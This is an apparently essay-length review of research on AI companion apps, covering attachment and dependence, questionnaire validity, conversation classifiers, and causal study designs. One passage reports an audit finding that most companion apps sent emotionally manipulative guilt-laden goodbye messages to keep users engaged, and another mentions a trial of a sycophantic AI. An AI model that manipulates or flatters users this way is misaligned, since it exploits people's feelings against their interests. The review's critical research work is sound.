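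One of the 12 studies was a survey of student Replika users in which 90% reported loneliness and 90% felt moderate to high support from the chatbot. That support fits a safe haven, but it also fits ordinary companionship. The figures don't show whether the students explored more of life because of Replika or would have struggled to stop using it. Mitchell and Jeon had already reviewed 30 studies of people and robots in *Exploring Emotional Connections*, and according to Dolan, they also complained that researchers rarely build on established theories of attachment.

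The Impram and Szabo review also has weaknesses. The team lost the records of its original search and had to reconstruct the selection by checking each source again. The resulting set is not exhaustive. It covers work up to 2025, includes two preprints, and mixes physical robots, scripted chatbots and modern language models, although the team analysed these separately. The review can show that claims of attachment or addiction haven't been established, but it includes too few studies to disprove them.

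Some users describe themselves as addicted. *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) sorts such accounts into escapist role-play, pseudosocial companionship and "epistemic rabbit holes". According to PsyPost's *Researchers identify three distinct faces of AI chatbot addiction*, the researchers analysed 334 posts and comments from 14 discussion boards, and users said that chatbots dominated their thoughts and that they had tried and failed to quit. If the accounts are accurate, at least some of these people meet the criteria for dependence. But the researchers selected posts relevant to the subject, so their counts don't measure how common the problem is, and a post isn't enough to rule out depression or another cause. *People are not becoming "AIholic"* (Ciudad-Fernández, von Hammerstein and Billieux, 2025) questions whether "ChatGPT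 addiction" is a sound concept.

### The case for unusually strong attachment

In *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, De Freitas (2026) takes nearly the opposite view from Impram and Szabo, arguing that users show all four markers of attachment and that companions provoke unusually strong attachment. He compares objects, celebrities, pets, humans and AI companions on seven features, such as being reciprocal, validating and non-judgemental. He credits only AI companions with all seven, at least in part. Humans fall short on availability and withholding judgement.

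He cites different research for each marker. For closeness, he cites interviews with 14 Replika users, some of whom kept the app open while they worked, and a survey in which Replika users felt closer to their companion than to anyone except a family member. For separation distress, he cites users who expected to mourn the loss of their companion more than that of any other technology. For the safe haven, he cites experiments in which talking to a companion briefly relieved loneliness.

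The evidence for a secure base is weaker, as De Freitas admits. He cites a six-week trial in which students with a wellness app came to feel more connected to their university, and a survey in which 18% of American teenagers used companions to practise social interactions. But someone can practise on an AI without being attached to it or drawing confidence from a bond with it.

Impram and Szabo's stricter standard explains much of the disagreement. De Freitas draws the four markers from different groups of people, and no study he cites shows the same users displaying all four towards the same AI. Replika users expected to mourn a pet more than their AI companion, so "hyper" seems to fit the bond only by comparison with other technologies. In a similar survey, ChatGPT users felt less close to ChatGPT than to any of the people they rated. Most people who seek company from AI use general assistants,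 so the hyper-attachment argument may apply only to the minority who use dedicated apps.

De Freitas's more original argument is that a companion that acts hurt or lonely can engage people's caregiving motives, which are separate from their motives for seeking comfort, as well as those comfort-seeking motives. In an audit of six major companion apps, he and his colleagues found that five used emotionally manipulative messages when a user tried to say goodbye, such as "I exist solely for you, remember?" A user who then leaves gives up a source of comfort and also seems to abandon someone in need.

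Relatedness includes giving care as well as receiving it, and De Freitas suggests that some users may give an AI care that would otherwise go to people. He predicts that feelings of responsibility and guilt towards the AI should help explain why some users withdraw from others, even after researchers account for how much comfort those users seek from it. Nobody has tested this prediction, but a study could do so fairly easily by asking about these feelings separately from comfort-seeking.

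De Freitas also cites evidence against treating companions as inherently addictive. In a 21-day trial with 183 people, researchers assigned some to chat with an AI companion daily and others to play word games. Four weeks after the trial, the word games had proved more habit-forming. However, the participants hadn't sought out a companion, so the trial may not have included the people most at risk.

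### How a bond develops over four weeks

Researchers need to follow people from the first conversation to see how a bond forms. Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025) tried this in *How AI Companionship Develops*, after surveying 303 American adults who used Replika or Character.AI. The survey covered how users saw their companion, what the relationship felt like, how much they engaged with and disclosed to it, and how attached or dependent they were.

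Hwang and colleagues proposed that when people think their AI companion is more capable of planning, remembering and communicating, they feel more as if they are with a friend. This feeling leads them to engage with it more, which in turn leads to more attachment and more signs of dependence. The associations in their survey fit this order, but a one-off survey can't establish it. When the researchers put engagement before the feeling of being with a friend, about half of the previously significant paths remained significant.

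Users didn't need to believe that the AI had feelings. On a seven-point scale, they rated their companion's ability to think and act at 4.7 on average, but its ability to feel at only 3.4. Once Hwang and colleagues accounted for other aspects of the relationship, users who felt comfortable with the AI, as if with a friend, were considerably more engaged. A sense that they and the AI were aware of each other was almost unrelated to engagement. This suggests that the old idea of a parasocial bond, based on liking and familiarity, still explains a good deal about companions, even though they can reply.

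Participants in the second study were recruited from survey participants who had shared chat records spanning more than a month. Once a week for four weeks, they talked to a new, plain chatbot built on GPT-4.1. It was instructed to listen, respond and keep its answers short, and it could draw on the previous weeks' conversations. After each session, participants answered the same questions about the new chatbot that they had answered about their own companion. The table shows how many points lower the new chatbot scored than the companion, on average, on the seven-point scale.

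| Measure | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seeming human-like | 0.13 | 0.67 | 0.35 | 0.27 |
| Parasocial interaction (like being with a friend) | 0.56 | 1.01 | 0.92 | 0.64 |
| Attachment | 0.30 | 0.79 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Intensity of the relationship | 0.92 | 1.17 | 0.95 | 0.81 |
| Expected withdrawal | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

The participants warmed to the new chatbot at once, cooled in the second week and warmed again from the third week on. Hwang and colleagues conclude that people can form a companion-like relationship within about a month, even with a generic chatbot. They extended the fitted curves to predict that most ratings would match those of people's own companions after two to four more sessions.

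Average attachment to the new chatbot was 4.63 after the first conversation and 4.65 after the fourth. It fell in between and recovered, but didn't grow overall. A single chat can't create a lasting bond, so much of the 4.63 must have come from somewhere else, most likely from what participants already felt about their own companions. Those who rated their own companion a point higher on attachment rated the new chatbot about 0.7 points higher. They may have been applying expectations from one relationship to another, or they may simply tend to give high ratings.

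Dropouts may also explain some of the recovery. The number of participants fell from 110 in the first week to 84 in the fourth, and less engaged people were more likely to leave. Those who stayed received $6.50 a week, so their return doesn't show that they wanted to come back. Even without these problems, four conversations would be too few to predict how the curves would continue.

Expected withdrawal barely changed. When people were asked whether they could imagine becoming restless or troubled if someone prohibited them from using the chatbot, their average answer stayed at about 2.9 in all four weeks. This is only somewhat reassuring, because few people would become dependent on something they use once a week.

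The answers about people's own companions are more informative. Average attachment was 4.8, above the middle of the scale, while expected withdrawal was 3.5, below it. Many users of dedicated apps apparently feel attached without expecting to suffer much if they had to stop. But *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?* describes a survey of 123 Replika users in which those who rated the relationship more highly also reported more signs of dependence, including withdrawal symptoms. Both surveys relied on self-reports, and people who have never had to go without their companion may be poor judges of how they would cope.

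## Do the questionnaires measure needs and dependence, and what can check them?

A user who agrees that an AI companion really understands them may be reporting a met need or showing a symptom of dependence. Liu, Shih and colleagues (2026), in *When loneliness amplifies the risk of problematic emotional dependence*, counted this agreement as a symptom. Among the 666 users they surveyed in China, those who reported more need satisfaction in the app also reported more dependence on it. This would be a concern for companions that meet users' needs well, but only if the two sets of questions really measured needs and dependence.

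### The main scales

Researchers most often measure the three needs with the Basic Psychological Need Satisfaction and Frustration Scale (BPNSFS), according to *Do Men Have No Need for “Feminist” Artificial Intelligence?* (Moradbakhti, Schreibelmayr and Mara, 2022). The table lists it with other scales that recur in studies of AI companions.

| Scale | Structure | Content, paraphrased | What it measures |
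|---|---|---|---|
| BPNSFS | 24 statements, usually rated from 1 to 5: four on the satisfaction of each need and four on its frustration | My choices reflect who I am; I feel pressured to do too much; I am good at what I do; I doubt my abilities; the people I care about care about me; people who matter to me are cold | The three needs |
| UCLA loneliness scale | Versions of different lengths, including three and eight items | How often I lack company or feel isolated | Loneliness, a proxy for relatedness |
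| Lubben social network scale (short form) | Six questions, three on family and three on friends | How many I hear from monthly, can confide in and could ask for help | Social ties, and so isolation |
| ADS-9 | Nine statements rated from 1 to 5 | Emotional need for another party | Emotional dependence, as studied in human relationships |
| PCUS | Statements rated from 1 to 5 | Signs of uncontrolled or harmful ChatGPT use | Problematic use |

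The BPNSFS's developers tested it on 1,051 students in the United States, China, Belgium and Peru. Students with higher satisfaction scores reported more vitality and life satisfaction, while those with higher frustration scores reported more symptoms of depression.

Some researchers merge the satisfaction and frustration halves of the scale. *Web-Based Formal Versus Informal Mindfulness Programs for University Students*, a randomised trial, reversed the frustration scores and averaged all 24 answers into one number. When the halves are merged, if Dan feels close to his sister but shut out by his football team, he may get the same middling score for relatedness as someone who feels neither close to anyone nor rejected. Liu and colleagues asked only about satisfaction, so their survey can't show whether a companion frustrates a need.

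A loneliness score can't replace a measure of relatedness frustration. Moradbakhti and her co-authors equate the two concepts, but the BPNSFS measures relatedness frustration with statements about exclusion, coldness, dislike and superficial relationships. A widower whose loving children live abroad could be very lonely without experiencing any of these.

The two dependence scales in the table come from a four-week trial reported in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025). Neither scale was made for AI companions, and a high score for problematic use may reflect functional rather than emotional dependence.

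### Borrowed measures of companionship

The wider field has even less agreement about what to measure. *Conceptualization, Operationalization, and Measurement of Machine Companionship* (Banks and Li, 2025) reviewed 71 works, gathered in October 2024, on relationships with robots, voice assistants, chatbots and other machines. In the 24 that used numerical self-reports of the experience, researchers measured more than 50 variables, but very few measured companionship itself. The most common choices were intimacy (seven studies), attachment (five) and trust (four).

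The five studies of attachment measured it differently. One measured psychological distance from the machine, another asked people whether they felt attached, and a third asked about closeness and liking. A fourth used "brand attachment", a marketing concept that includes finding a product irreplaceable. The fifth recorded people's general attachment style, which describes the person rather than their bond with a machine. As Banks and Li describe them, none covers all four functions of attachment (closeness, distress at separation, safe haven and secure base), so an average of "attachment" across the five would combine different things.

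Researchers had adapted 28 of the measures from measures of human relationships, often without checking that they worked for machines. Four more were adapted from measures that were themselves adaptations. A statement's meaning can easily change when it is adapted. For example, "I could count on them in a crisis" is a judgement about loyalty when it describes a friend, but it may mean only that the service is usually available when it describes a chatbot.

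Banks (2025), in *Measuring Machine Companionship*, tried to build a better questionnaire. She had 467 users rate 44 statements about their connection with a particular AI. Three quarters of them rated a general-purpose assistant. She kept twelve statements in two groups, one about a purposeful, inspiring and meaningful exchange, and the other about being together, sharing experiences and caring for each other. Responses from a second sample of 249 users broadly confirmed the grouping.

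In the first sample, scores on the new scale accounted for about 32% of the variation in relatedness satisfaction but under 2% of the variation in loneliness. In the second, they had no link with loneliness. Researchers would therefore have reached opposite conclusions about whether companionship with an AI has much to do with people's social needs, depending on whether they used only a relatedness scale or only a loneliness scale.

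Banks describes the measure only as an adaptation of the BPNSFS statements, so it is unclear whether it covered relatedness to people or to the AI. She reasoned that if companions displace people, users with a stronger AI bond should report less relatedness, which makes sense if the statements were about people. But she interpreted the positive link as a sign that the AI satisfies the need, which fits statements about the AI better. The link is evidence against displacement if the statements were about people, but if they were about the AI, it shows little more than a correlation between two measures of closeness to the AI.

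Banks and *Mind Perception Influences Perceived AI Companionability* (2026) both aim to keep companionship separate from its benefits. This is sound, because a study can't test whether companionship helps people if its definition of companionship already includes being helped. However, one of the twelve statements, that the connection "makes me better", describes a benefit.

### A worked example: 666 users in China

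Liu and colleagues recruited participants through online communities for AI companion users on Weibo and Xiaohongshu, two Chinese social media platforms, between February and April 2026. Two thirds of the participants used their AI mainly for role-play, virtual romance or psychological support. Participants rated statements from 1 to 7 about how human-like the AI seemed, how far their needs were satisfied while using it, how dependent on it they were and how lonely they felt.

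With human-likeness and loneliness held constant, one SD more need satisfaction in the app went with 0.317 SD more dependence. Liu and colleagues say that a single survey can't establish that companions make people dependent by meeting their needs. Users might instead rate the app more highly because they depend on it.

The result also doesn't show which need matters. The study had two statements per need, and when Liu and colleagues modelled autonomy, relatedness and competence separately, the three correlated at between 0.976 and 0.995, where 1 would mean they were indistinguishable. The BPNSFS developers had found correlations of 0.47 to 0.61 between satisfaction scores in half of their student sample. *Satisfied and Secured*, a study of environmental behaviour, found correlations of 0.73 to 0.81 and abandoned separate scores. Both of those studies correlated raw scores, and random error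 lowers such correlations, whereas Liu and colleagues estimated theirs with the error removed. The true gap is smaller than it looks, but 0.976 is still extremely high.

The wording probably explains much of it. The autonomy statements were about expressing oneself freely and sincerely to the AI, and the competence statements were about expressing oneself effectively and interacting with ease. Almost anyone who enjoys the conversations would agree with all four statements, and none of them is about doing anything well outside the chat.

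People can tell autonomy, competence and relatedness apart when an AI affects them differently, so the three scores don't have to rise or fall together. Moradbakhti and her co-authors showed 282 people a video of an AI finance coach that acted either more or less independently, with a male or female voice. The versions differed strongly in how well they satisfied viewers' need for autonomy, but not significantly for competence or relatedness. The difference came from the men, who felt more autonomous with the less independent female-voiced coach. However, watching a video is very different from living with a companion.

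### Could overlapping questions explain the link with dependence?

Only some of the dependence statements in the Chinese survey are about losing control or carrying on despite harm.

| Statement, paraphrased | What it most resembles |
|---|---|
| I have tried to cut down and failed | Loss of control |
| I get irritable or anxious when I can't use it | Distress at separation, which attachment also causes |
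| I know too much is bad for me but struggle to control it | Loss of control despite harm |
| It really understands me as a person | Satisfied relatedness, or seeing the AI as human-like |
| I am specially attached to it and need it more and more to stay stable | Attachment and growing reliance |
| I sometimes choose it over talking to people | Displacement |

Overlap of this kind can make two scales correlate even when the things they are meant to measure are unrelated. Suppose a need-satisfaction scale and a dependence scale have six statements each, and any two statements about the same thing correlate at 0.6. Suppose also that satisfaction is unrelated to dependence, but two of the six statements on the dependence scale actually measure satisfaction. The total scores will then correlate at about 0.39, entirely because of those two statements.

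Liu and colleagues used the heterotrait–monotrait ratio (HTMT) to check whether their scales duplicated one another. HTMT divides the average correlation between statements on different scales by the typical correlation between statements on the same scale. A value near 1 means the two scales measure the same thing, and researchers commonly become concerned at 0.85. The ratio for needs and dependence was 0.579, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.523 to 0.629.

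This is good evidence that the scales aren't duplicates, but it doesn't rule out partial overlap. In the invented example, where overlap produces the whole correlation, the ratio is only 0.49. Even if half the dependence statements measured satisfaction, the ratio would be 0.79 and still pass. Liu and colleagues accept that similar wording may inflate their associations even when the ratio passes.

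Their other results are a better defence. Their statistical model predicted about 28% of the variation in answers about feeling understood and 30% in answers about failing to cut down. If overlap were driving the link, the model should have predicted the first much better than the second. Dropping the suspicious statement would therefore probably change the association little.

The same uniformity also creates another problem. When Liu and colleagues split dependence into loss of control and emotional reliance, the two correlated at 0.9998. Maya, who may be attached to her AI but has shown no sign of losing control, should score high on emotional reliance and low on loss of control. The correlation implies that almost none of the 666 users were like her, which is hard to believe.

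The figure of 0.317 can't be mainly due to participants agreeing with every statement, though some may have done so. Agreement raised the score on every statement about human-likeness and about anxiety in close relationships, yet the ratio between these two scales was only 0.142. More likely, people for whom the AI matters a great deal endorsed any strong statement about it, good or bad. The 0.317 would then partly reflect how much they cared about the companion in general.

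The loneliness results need similar caution. Lonelier users reported more need satisfaction in the app (a correlation of 0.338), which would be odd if the scores measured need satisfaction in their lives as a whole. Need satisfaction was also more strongly linked to dependence among lonelier users (a slope of 0.41 at high loneliness, compared with 0.23 at low loneliness). But among the 583 users of the five named companion products, this difference was smaller and no longer statistically significant. As published, the loneliness questions begin with "How often", although participants answered on a scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree".

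### Who, by what standard, and for whose benefit?

One of those loneliness questions asks how often people feel there is someone they can talk to. Dan could answer "always" because he is thinking of his app. His loneliness score would then fall even though he had no more contact with people, and a researcher might report that the companion had improved his social life. The Lubben scale has the same weakness if users count an AI among their friends.

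*Having the Cake and Eating It Too* adapted the BPNSFS for workplace research by adding "At the workplace where I work…" to the start of each statement and leaving the rest unchanged. Companion researchers could similarly ask every question twice, once about "the people in my life" and once about "my AI companion".

Long use may also change the standard people use when they answer. If Dan's friends start to seem slow compared with the app, he may rate them as cold and distant, and his relatedness score would drop even though they treat him the same. Researchers can check for this change by asking people to rate the same fictional case at each survey, such as a woman whose two friends ring every Sunday. If Dan calls her well connected in January and neglected in June, his standard has changed.

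Some groups understand the same statement differently. The BPNSFS developers dropped two statements, about having a real say and doing things one's own way, because they worked poorly in the Chinese sample, where the phrases may suggest independence more than autonomy. The remaining 24 statements worked similarly in all four countries.

For companions, the most important comparison may be between users of different products. In Banks's first sample, people with general-purpose assistants scored slightly higher on purposeful exchange (5.44 out of 7) than people with dedicated companion apps (4.93), but the difference disappeared in the second sample. The first result may mean that assistants are more rewarding, or it may reflect the scale's wording. Two of the seven statements describe the connection as collaborative and as a purposeful exchange, which fits planning a week with ChatGPT better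 than flirting with a character.

Participants also guess what researchers hope or fear to find. Liu and colleagues explained the study's purpose in the questionnaire and recruited from communities of companion users. Some of these users may want to defend a hobby that outsiders mock, while others may exaggerate their troubles because they think researchers studying dependence want to hear about them. In the trial described by Phang and colleagues, participants answered questions about their emotions and their feelings towards ChatGPT every week for a month, and most could probably work out what concerned the researchers. Keeping the hypothesis from participants helps a little, but recording something they do helps more.

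### Checks beyond the questionnaire

Usage logs are the obvious first check on the questionnaires, because people estimate their own screen time poorly. Phang and colleagues asked trial participants to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. According to the logs, most participants stayed close to the minimum and a few used it far more.

Hours of use alone can't distinguish Maya from someone in trouble, but they are more useful when compared with how much people intended to use the app. A researcher could ask Dan each Sunday how much he wants to use it that week and then check his answer against the log. If he keeps exceeding that amount, that is fairly direct evidence about his autonomy. If he plans three hours a day and uses it for three, the log gives no reason to doubt that he is choosing freely. One company's logs will miss his use of other companies' apps.

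Daily sampling relies less on memory. Researchers send short questions to Dan's phone at varying times instead of asking him in June how connected he has felt this spring. They can ask whether he has spoken to anyone in the past two hours, how close he felt to them and whether he has used the app since. Combining the answers with usage logs, as Ballou and colleagues did for games, would also suit studies of companions. Prompts that arrive only after a chat, like the daily mood questions in the ChatGPT trial, can't show how people feel during the rest of the day. Daily answers are also still self-reports, so a wish to please the researchers can bias them.

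Friends and partners can report things the user doesn't notice. Dan's sister knows whether he still asks about her job, which is evidence about whether he cares for others, one half of relatedness. She doesn't know how he feels at midnight, and if she dislikes the app, she may blame it for problems it didn't cause. Her account is most useful on specific behaviour, such as whether he rang on her birthday. Researchers should expect the most isolated users to have nobody to nominate.

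Counting human contact avoids some of this. Liu and colleagues asked how many days a week participants met family or friends in person. About 12% said none, and 21% said every day or nearly every day. They used the answers only to adjust their model, but a study of whether AI companions displace human contact would make that contact a main outcome. Phone records of calls and messages are more exact than memory and can show who started each one. They can't show how good the contact was, and Dan might call his sister half as often because their calls have become more satisfying.

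Skill tests taken without the AI can also check whether someone has become better at dealing with people. Letting participants choose whether to say goodbye to an AI can reveal attachment, though not dependence.

### Classifying conversations

Companies that run chatbots can also examine what users type. Phang and colleagues, a team from OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, did this on a large scale without anyone reading the conversations. They wrote 25 classifiers, each of which instructs a language model to answer a narrow question, such as whether the assistant has called the user by a pet name.

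The model first checks a whole conversation for signs of loneliness, vulnerability, problematic use, low or high self-esteem, or possible dependence. If it finds none, it stops. Otherwise it answers whichever of 20 more specific questions are relevant. Twelve of these are about the user's messages (seeking support, for instance), six are about the assistant's, and two are about exchanges between them. The team applied the system to more than three million ChatGPT conversations and surveyed over 4,000 users in late 2024.

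They looked most closely at about 6,000 heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode who spoke mostly English. Most of these users triggered any given classifier in almost none of their conversations, and this was true for most of the classifiers. The top tenth triggered them regularly, and a few users did so in more than half of their conversations. An average across all users would have hidden this small group almost completely.

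The classifications also agreed with users' self-reports. Among roughly 400 users with both, those who considered ChatGPT a friend more often showed it affection, sought its support and attributed human qualities to it. Most questionnaires lack this kind of cross-check, but it confirms only that the classifiers detect feelings about the AI. Nobody compared the classifications with need satisfaction in the rest of life, where they could miss problems because someone who has stopped seeing friends may never mention it to ChatGPT.

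The classifiers can err in several other ways. The team analysed only conversations in English and validated each classifier on a small set of examples. The model classified voice chats from transcripts, which omit tone of voice. A love scene in a role-play may look like affection for the AI. A warmer chatbot will trigger the classifiers that label its own messages, whatever the user feels. Phang and colleagues present the results as broad patterns, not as judgements about individual conversations.

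Even an accurate classifier will raise many false alarms when what it is looking for is rare. Suppose 50 of 10,000 conversations show emotional dependence, and a classifier catches 90% of them while wrongly flagging 1% of the others. It will flag 45 real cases and about 100 false ones. A company that reported all 145 would overstate the problem almost threefold. A stricter classifier could reduce the false alarms but miss most of the real cases.

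Long conversations also raise the risk of false alarms. In the trial, the team counted a conversation as positive if the classifier flagged any message or exchange in it. With a 1% chance of error per message, and errors independent of one another, a conversation with 50 messages would have a 39% chance of at least one false alarm. Heavy users tend to have more to classify, so they could look more emotional than they are. Phang and colleagues ran an additional analysis to adjust for this. For the platform data, they had the model judge each conversation as a whole, which avoids this problem.

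Classifiers are therefore best used alongside other measures of the same people. The table below lists a suggested combination for each need. The life-level questions draw on the BPNSFS and, for effects that people attribute to the technology itself, the TENS-Life scale.

| Need | In-app measure | Life-level measure | Behavioural check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Feeling free to start, steer and end conversations with the AI | Satisfaction and frustration of autonomy, including whether use crowds out things the person values | Planned use compared with logged use, and the outcome of attempts to cut down |
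| Competence | Feeling able to express oneself to the AI and get useful help from it | Satisfaction and frustration of competence in activities away from the AI | Performance on a relevant task without the AI |
| Relatedness | Feeling cared for by the AI and, asked separately, caring for it | Satisfaction and frustration of relatedness with people, with loneliness reported alongside | Calls, messages and meetings with people, including those the user starts, and a friend's report of support given and received |

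## Which study designs can show that the companion caused the change?

A researcher could use every measure in that table, find that companion users are lonelier than other people and less close to those around them, and still not know why. There are at least three possible explanations, and all of them could be true of the same person. Lonely people may seek out companions. Companions may make people lonelier, for example by taking up evenings they would have spent with friends. Or something else may cause both the loneliness and the companion use, as when Dan's sister moved abroad, which left him lonely and also gave him a reason to download the app.

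The app's effect on Dan is the difference between how lonely he is this June and how lonely he would have been this June without it. *These are not the effects you are looking for* (Rohrer and Murayama, 2023) explains that nobody can observe this difference for one person, because only one of the two Junes happens. Every study design needs a substitute for the June without the app, and some substitutes are much better than others.

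### One-off surveys

A one-off survey compares people who use companions with people who use them less or not at all. Researchers can adjust for differences they asked about, such as age or living alone, but not for those they didn't, such as a bereavement. They also can't tell whether loneliness or companion use came first.

Finding no link between companion use and loneliness wouldn't show that companions have no effect. If lonely people seek out companions and the companions make them less lonely, users may end up as lonely as everyone else. A survey of current users also misses people who have stopped. It would leave out P7, who deleted a therapeutic chat after deciding they could manage without it, and anyone who quit because the app made things worse.

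### Panel studies

A panel study at least shows what came first. Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for a year and looked for effects in both directions.

Psychologists have usually analysed such data with the cross-lagged panel model, which predicts each score from both earlier scores:

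loneliness in June = constant + carry-over × loneliness in January + cross-effect × use in January + error

use in June = constant + carry-over × use in January + cross-effect × loneliness in January + error

Each equation has its own carry-over and cross-effect. In the equation for loneliness, the cross-effect indicates whether, among people who were equally lonely in January, those who used a companion more were lonelier in June. But Hamaker, Kuiper and Grasman (2015) showed in *A critique of the cross-lagged panel model* that this result can be misleading when people differ from one another in lasting ways.

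The invented data below show how. Loneliness is on the scale from 8 to 32, and use is in hours a day.

| Person | Usual loneliness | Usual use | January loneliness | January use | June loneliness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ed | 14 | 1 | 12 | 0.5 | 14 |
| Fay | 14 | 1 | 16 | 1.5 | 14 |
| Gus | 18 | 3 | 16 | 3.5 | 18 |
| Hana | 18 | 3 | 20 | 2.5 | 18 |

In this example, the companion has no effect on loneliness. Fay and Gus were equally lonely in January, when Fay was lonelier than usual and Gus less lonely than usual. By June both had returned to their usual levels, which left Gus four points lonelier than Fay. He also used his companion for two hours a day more. The ordinary model, fitted to all four people, still gives a cross-effect of about 1.3 points of loneliness for each extra hour. People who are usually lonelier also usually use the app more, so Gus's return to his usual loneliness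 appears in the model as an effect of the app.

Hamaker and colleagues' alternative, the random-intercept cross-lagged panel model, first splits every score into three parts:

score = group mean at that time + the person's stable level + temporary deviation

The group's mean loneliness is 16. Gus's stable level is 2 points above it, and in January he was 2 points below his own usual level, so his score was 16 + 2 − 2 = 16. The model then uses only the deviations:

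loneliness deviation in June = carry-over × loneliness deviation in January + cross-effect × use deviation in January + error

In January, Fay and Gus used the app for half an hour more than usual, while Ed and Hana used it for half an hour less. All four were back to their usual level of loneliness in June, so the estimated cross-effect is zero, which is correct.

In a real study, researchers have to estimate a person's usual level, which takes at least three surveys with this model. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed Character.AI users only twice, about a year apart.

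The same problem appears in real data. *The Cross-Lagged Panel Model Almost Always Provides Evidence for Causal Effects* reports a test of the ordinary model on randomly chosen pairs of variables from a large panel study, all moderately correlated at a single point in time. The model gave "significant" causal effects for 98% of the pairs, and the median effect was larger than the median in the published literature. The simulations in *Why the Cross-Lagged Panel Model Is Almost Never the Right Choice* (Lucas, 2023) led to much the same conclusion. Imprecise questionnaires can also create false effects, because an unusually high or low score tends to be less extreme next time. *The Spurious Prospective Associations Model (SPAM)* explains a link over time between loneliness and social anxiety in this way, without assuming that either affects the other. A cross-effect from the ordinary model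 is therefore very weak evidence that a companion had any effect.

The random-intercept model removes only stable differences between people. If Dan is depressed from February to July, the depression may make him use the app more than usual in March and feel lonelier than usual in June. *Spurious effects in random-intercept cross-lagged panel models* (Sorjonen, Nilsonne and colleagues, 2026) simulated 10,000 people with two traits that did not affect each other but were both influenced by a condition that lasted from one survey to the next. The model still estimated effects between the traits, and these grew as the condition became more persistent.

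Sorjonen and colleagues suggest also running the analysis backwards. If the app makes people lonelier, then among people who are equally lonely in June, those who used it more in January should have been less lonely in January, since the app would have increased their loneliness more. When the team tried this on published data from 1,856 Dutch teenagers, the reported effects between self-esteem and problem eating failed the test.

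The random-intercept model can also miss real effects. Someone who has talked to a companion for exactly two hours a day for three years has no deviations in use, so any effect on them becomes part of their stable level. Usami (2022), in *Statistical Models for the Inference of Within-person Relations*, points out that the model assumes stable levels are unrelated to the deviations, which may be false if, for example, people who are usually lonely are also having a worse year than usual. *Against the ubiquity of the random intercept cross-lagged panel model* argues against making it the default. Panel evidence is most convincing when researchers run at least three surveys, measure the most likely common causes and get similar results from several models.

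### Matched comparisons from online records

Researchers can use existing posts instead of surveys, comparing what people wrote before and after they started using a companion. *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (2025) does this with Reddit. The researchers identified 3,451 people who had written "my Replika" or "my Rep", and collected their posts from the year before and the year after they first posted in a Replika community. They built three comparison groups from people who posted about general chatbots such as ChatGPT, about voice assistants, or about neither.

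People in the group without AI have no starting date, so the researchers gave each of them a placebo date. They then used earlier data about each person to estimate how likely that person was to belong to the Replika group, and matched people with similar estimates. Finally, they compared how much each group changed. If 4% of Replika users' posts expressed loneliness before and 6% afterwards, while the share in the matched group rose from 4% to 5%, the estimated effect would be one percentage point.

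This removes any stable difference between the groups and any trend they share. People wrote the posts at the time and not for a researcher, so the data don't depend on memory or reflect a wish to please. But matching can't account for an event that left no trace in earlier posts. If people join a Replika community in the week after a break-up, the effects of the break-up could be mistaken for effects of the companion.

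The starting date is also uncertain, because it marks someone's first post about Replika rather than their first conversation with it. By then, they might have used the app for months, or they might only be asking whether to try it. The outcomes are features of language, such as the share of posts that a classifier labels as lonely. Someone who finds a community where people discuss loneliness openly may write about it more without feeling lonelier.

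### Trials that give people a companion

Randomisation deals with all of these problems. If chance decides who gets a companion, break-ups, depression and other factors, including unmeasured ones, should be about equally common in both groups. The difference between the groups' average outcomes is then an estimate of the average effect of being given a companion.

The interpretation of an effect depends on what the comparison group did. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) reports the 21-day trial cited by De Freitas, in which participants spent at least ten minutes a day on either Replika or word games. Both groups did a daily task with text on a screen, so having such a task can't explain a difference between them.

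| The other group gets | What the trial can answer | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Is being given a companion better than carrying on as usual? | Whether any daily task, or the researchers' attention, would have done as much |
| A journal | Does getting a reply add anything to putting feelings into words? | Whether the content of the reply matters |
| A word game | Does talking to the AI do more than another pastime on a screen? | Whether the benefit comes from the AI or from talking about oneself |
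| A human to talk to | Is the AI as good as this person? | How it compares with a close friend, if the person was a stranger |
| A different AI | Does this feature or manner make a difference? | Whether either AI is better than none |

A study's result depends on what the companion is compared with, since a companion could help more than doing nothing but less than a phone call. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas and colleagues, 2026) includes a comparison with talking to another person, which is a much harder test than a comparison with doing nothing. To test for displacement, the most useful comparison would be with whatever the companion replaces.

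People who choose a companion usually have a reason, and they decide when to open it. A trial participant who has to chat for ten minutes a day to get paid may not be acting autonomously at all, which is a particular problem for research on self-determination theory. The trial then estimates the effect of assigned conversations on people who may never have wanted them, which could be quite different from the effect on people who chose a companion themselves.

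### Trials that vary the AI's behaviour

Researchers can also give everyone an AI and randomise how it behaves. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports the four-week ChatGPT trial that Phang and colleagues also described. The trial divided 981 participants into nine groups, one for each combination of mode (text, neutral voice or engaging voice) and conversation type (open-ended, personal or non-personal).

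This design can show whether a voice or a topic matters, but not whether using ChatGPT was better than not using it, because every participant used it. Loneliness fell slightly over the four weeks, but Fang and colleagues say that holidays or the season could explain this.

Adding a group without AI helps, as long as researchers otherwise treat it like the other groups. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, randomly assigned 1,400 American adults to a sycophantic AI, a challenging one, a neutral one or none. The three AI groups answered weekly surveys, while the group without AI completed only the first and last. Comparing the sycophantic AI with the neutral one isolates the effect of sycophancy quite well. Comparing an AI group with the group without AI also includes the effects of having sessions and answering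 questions about them.

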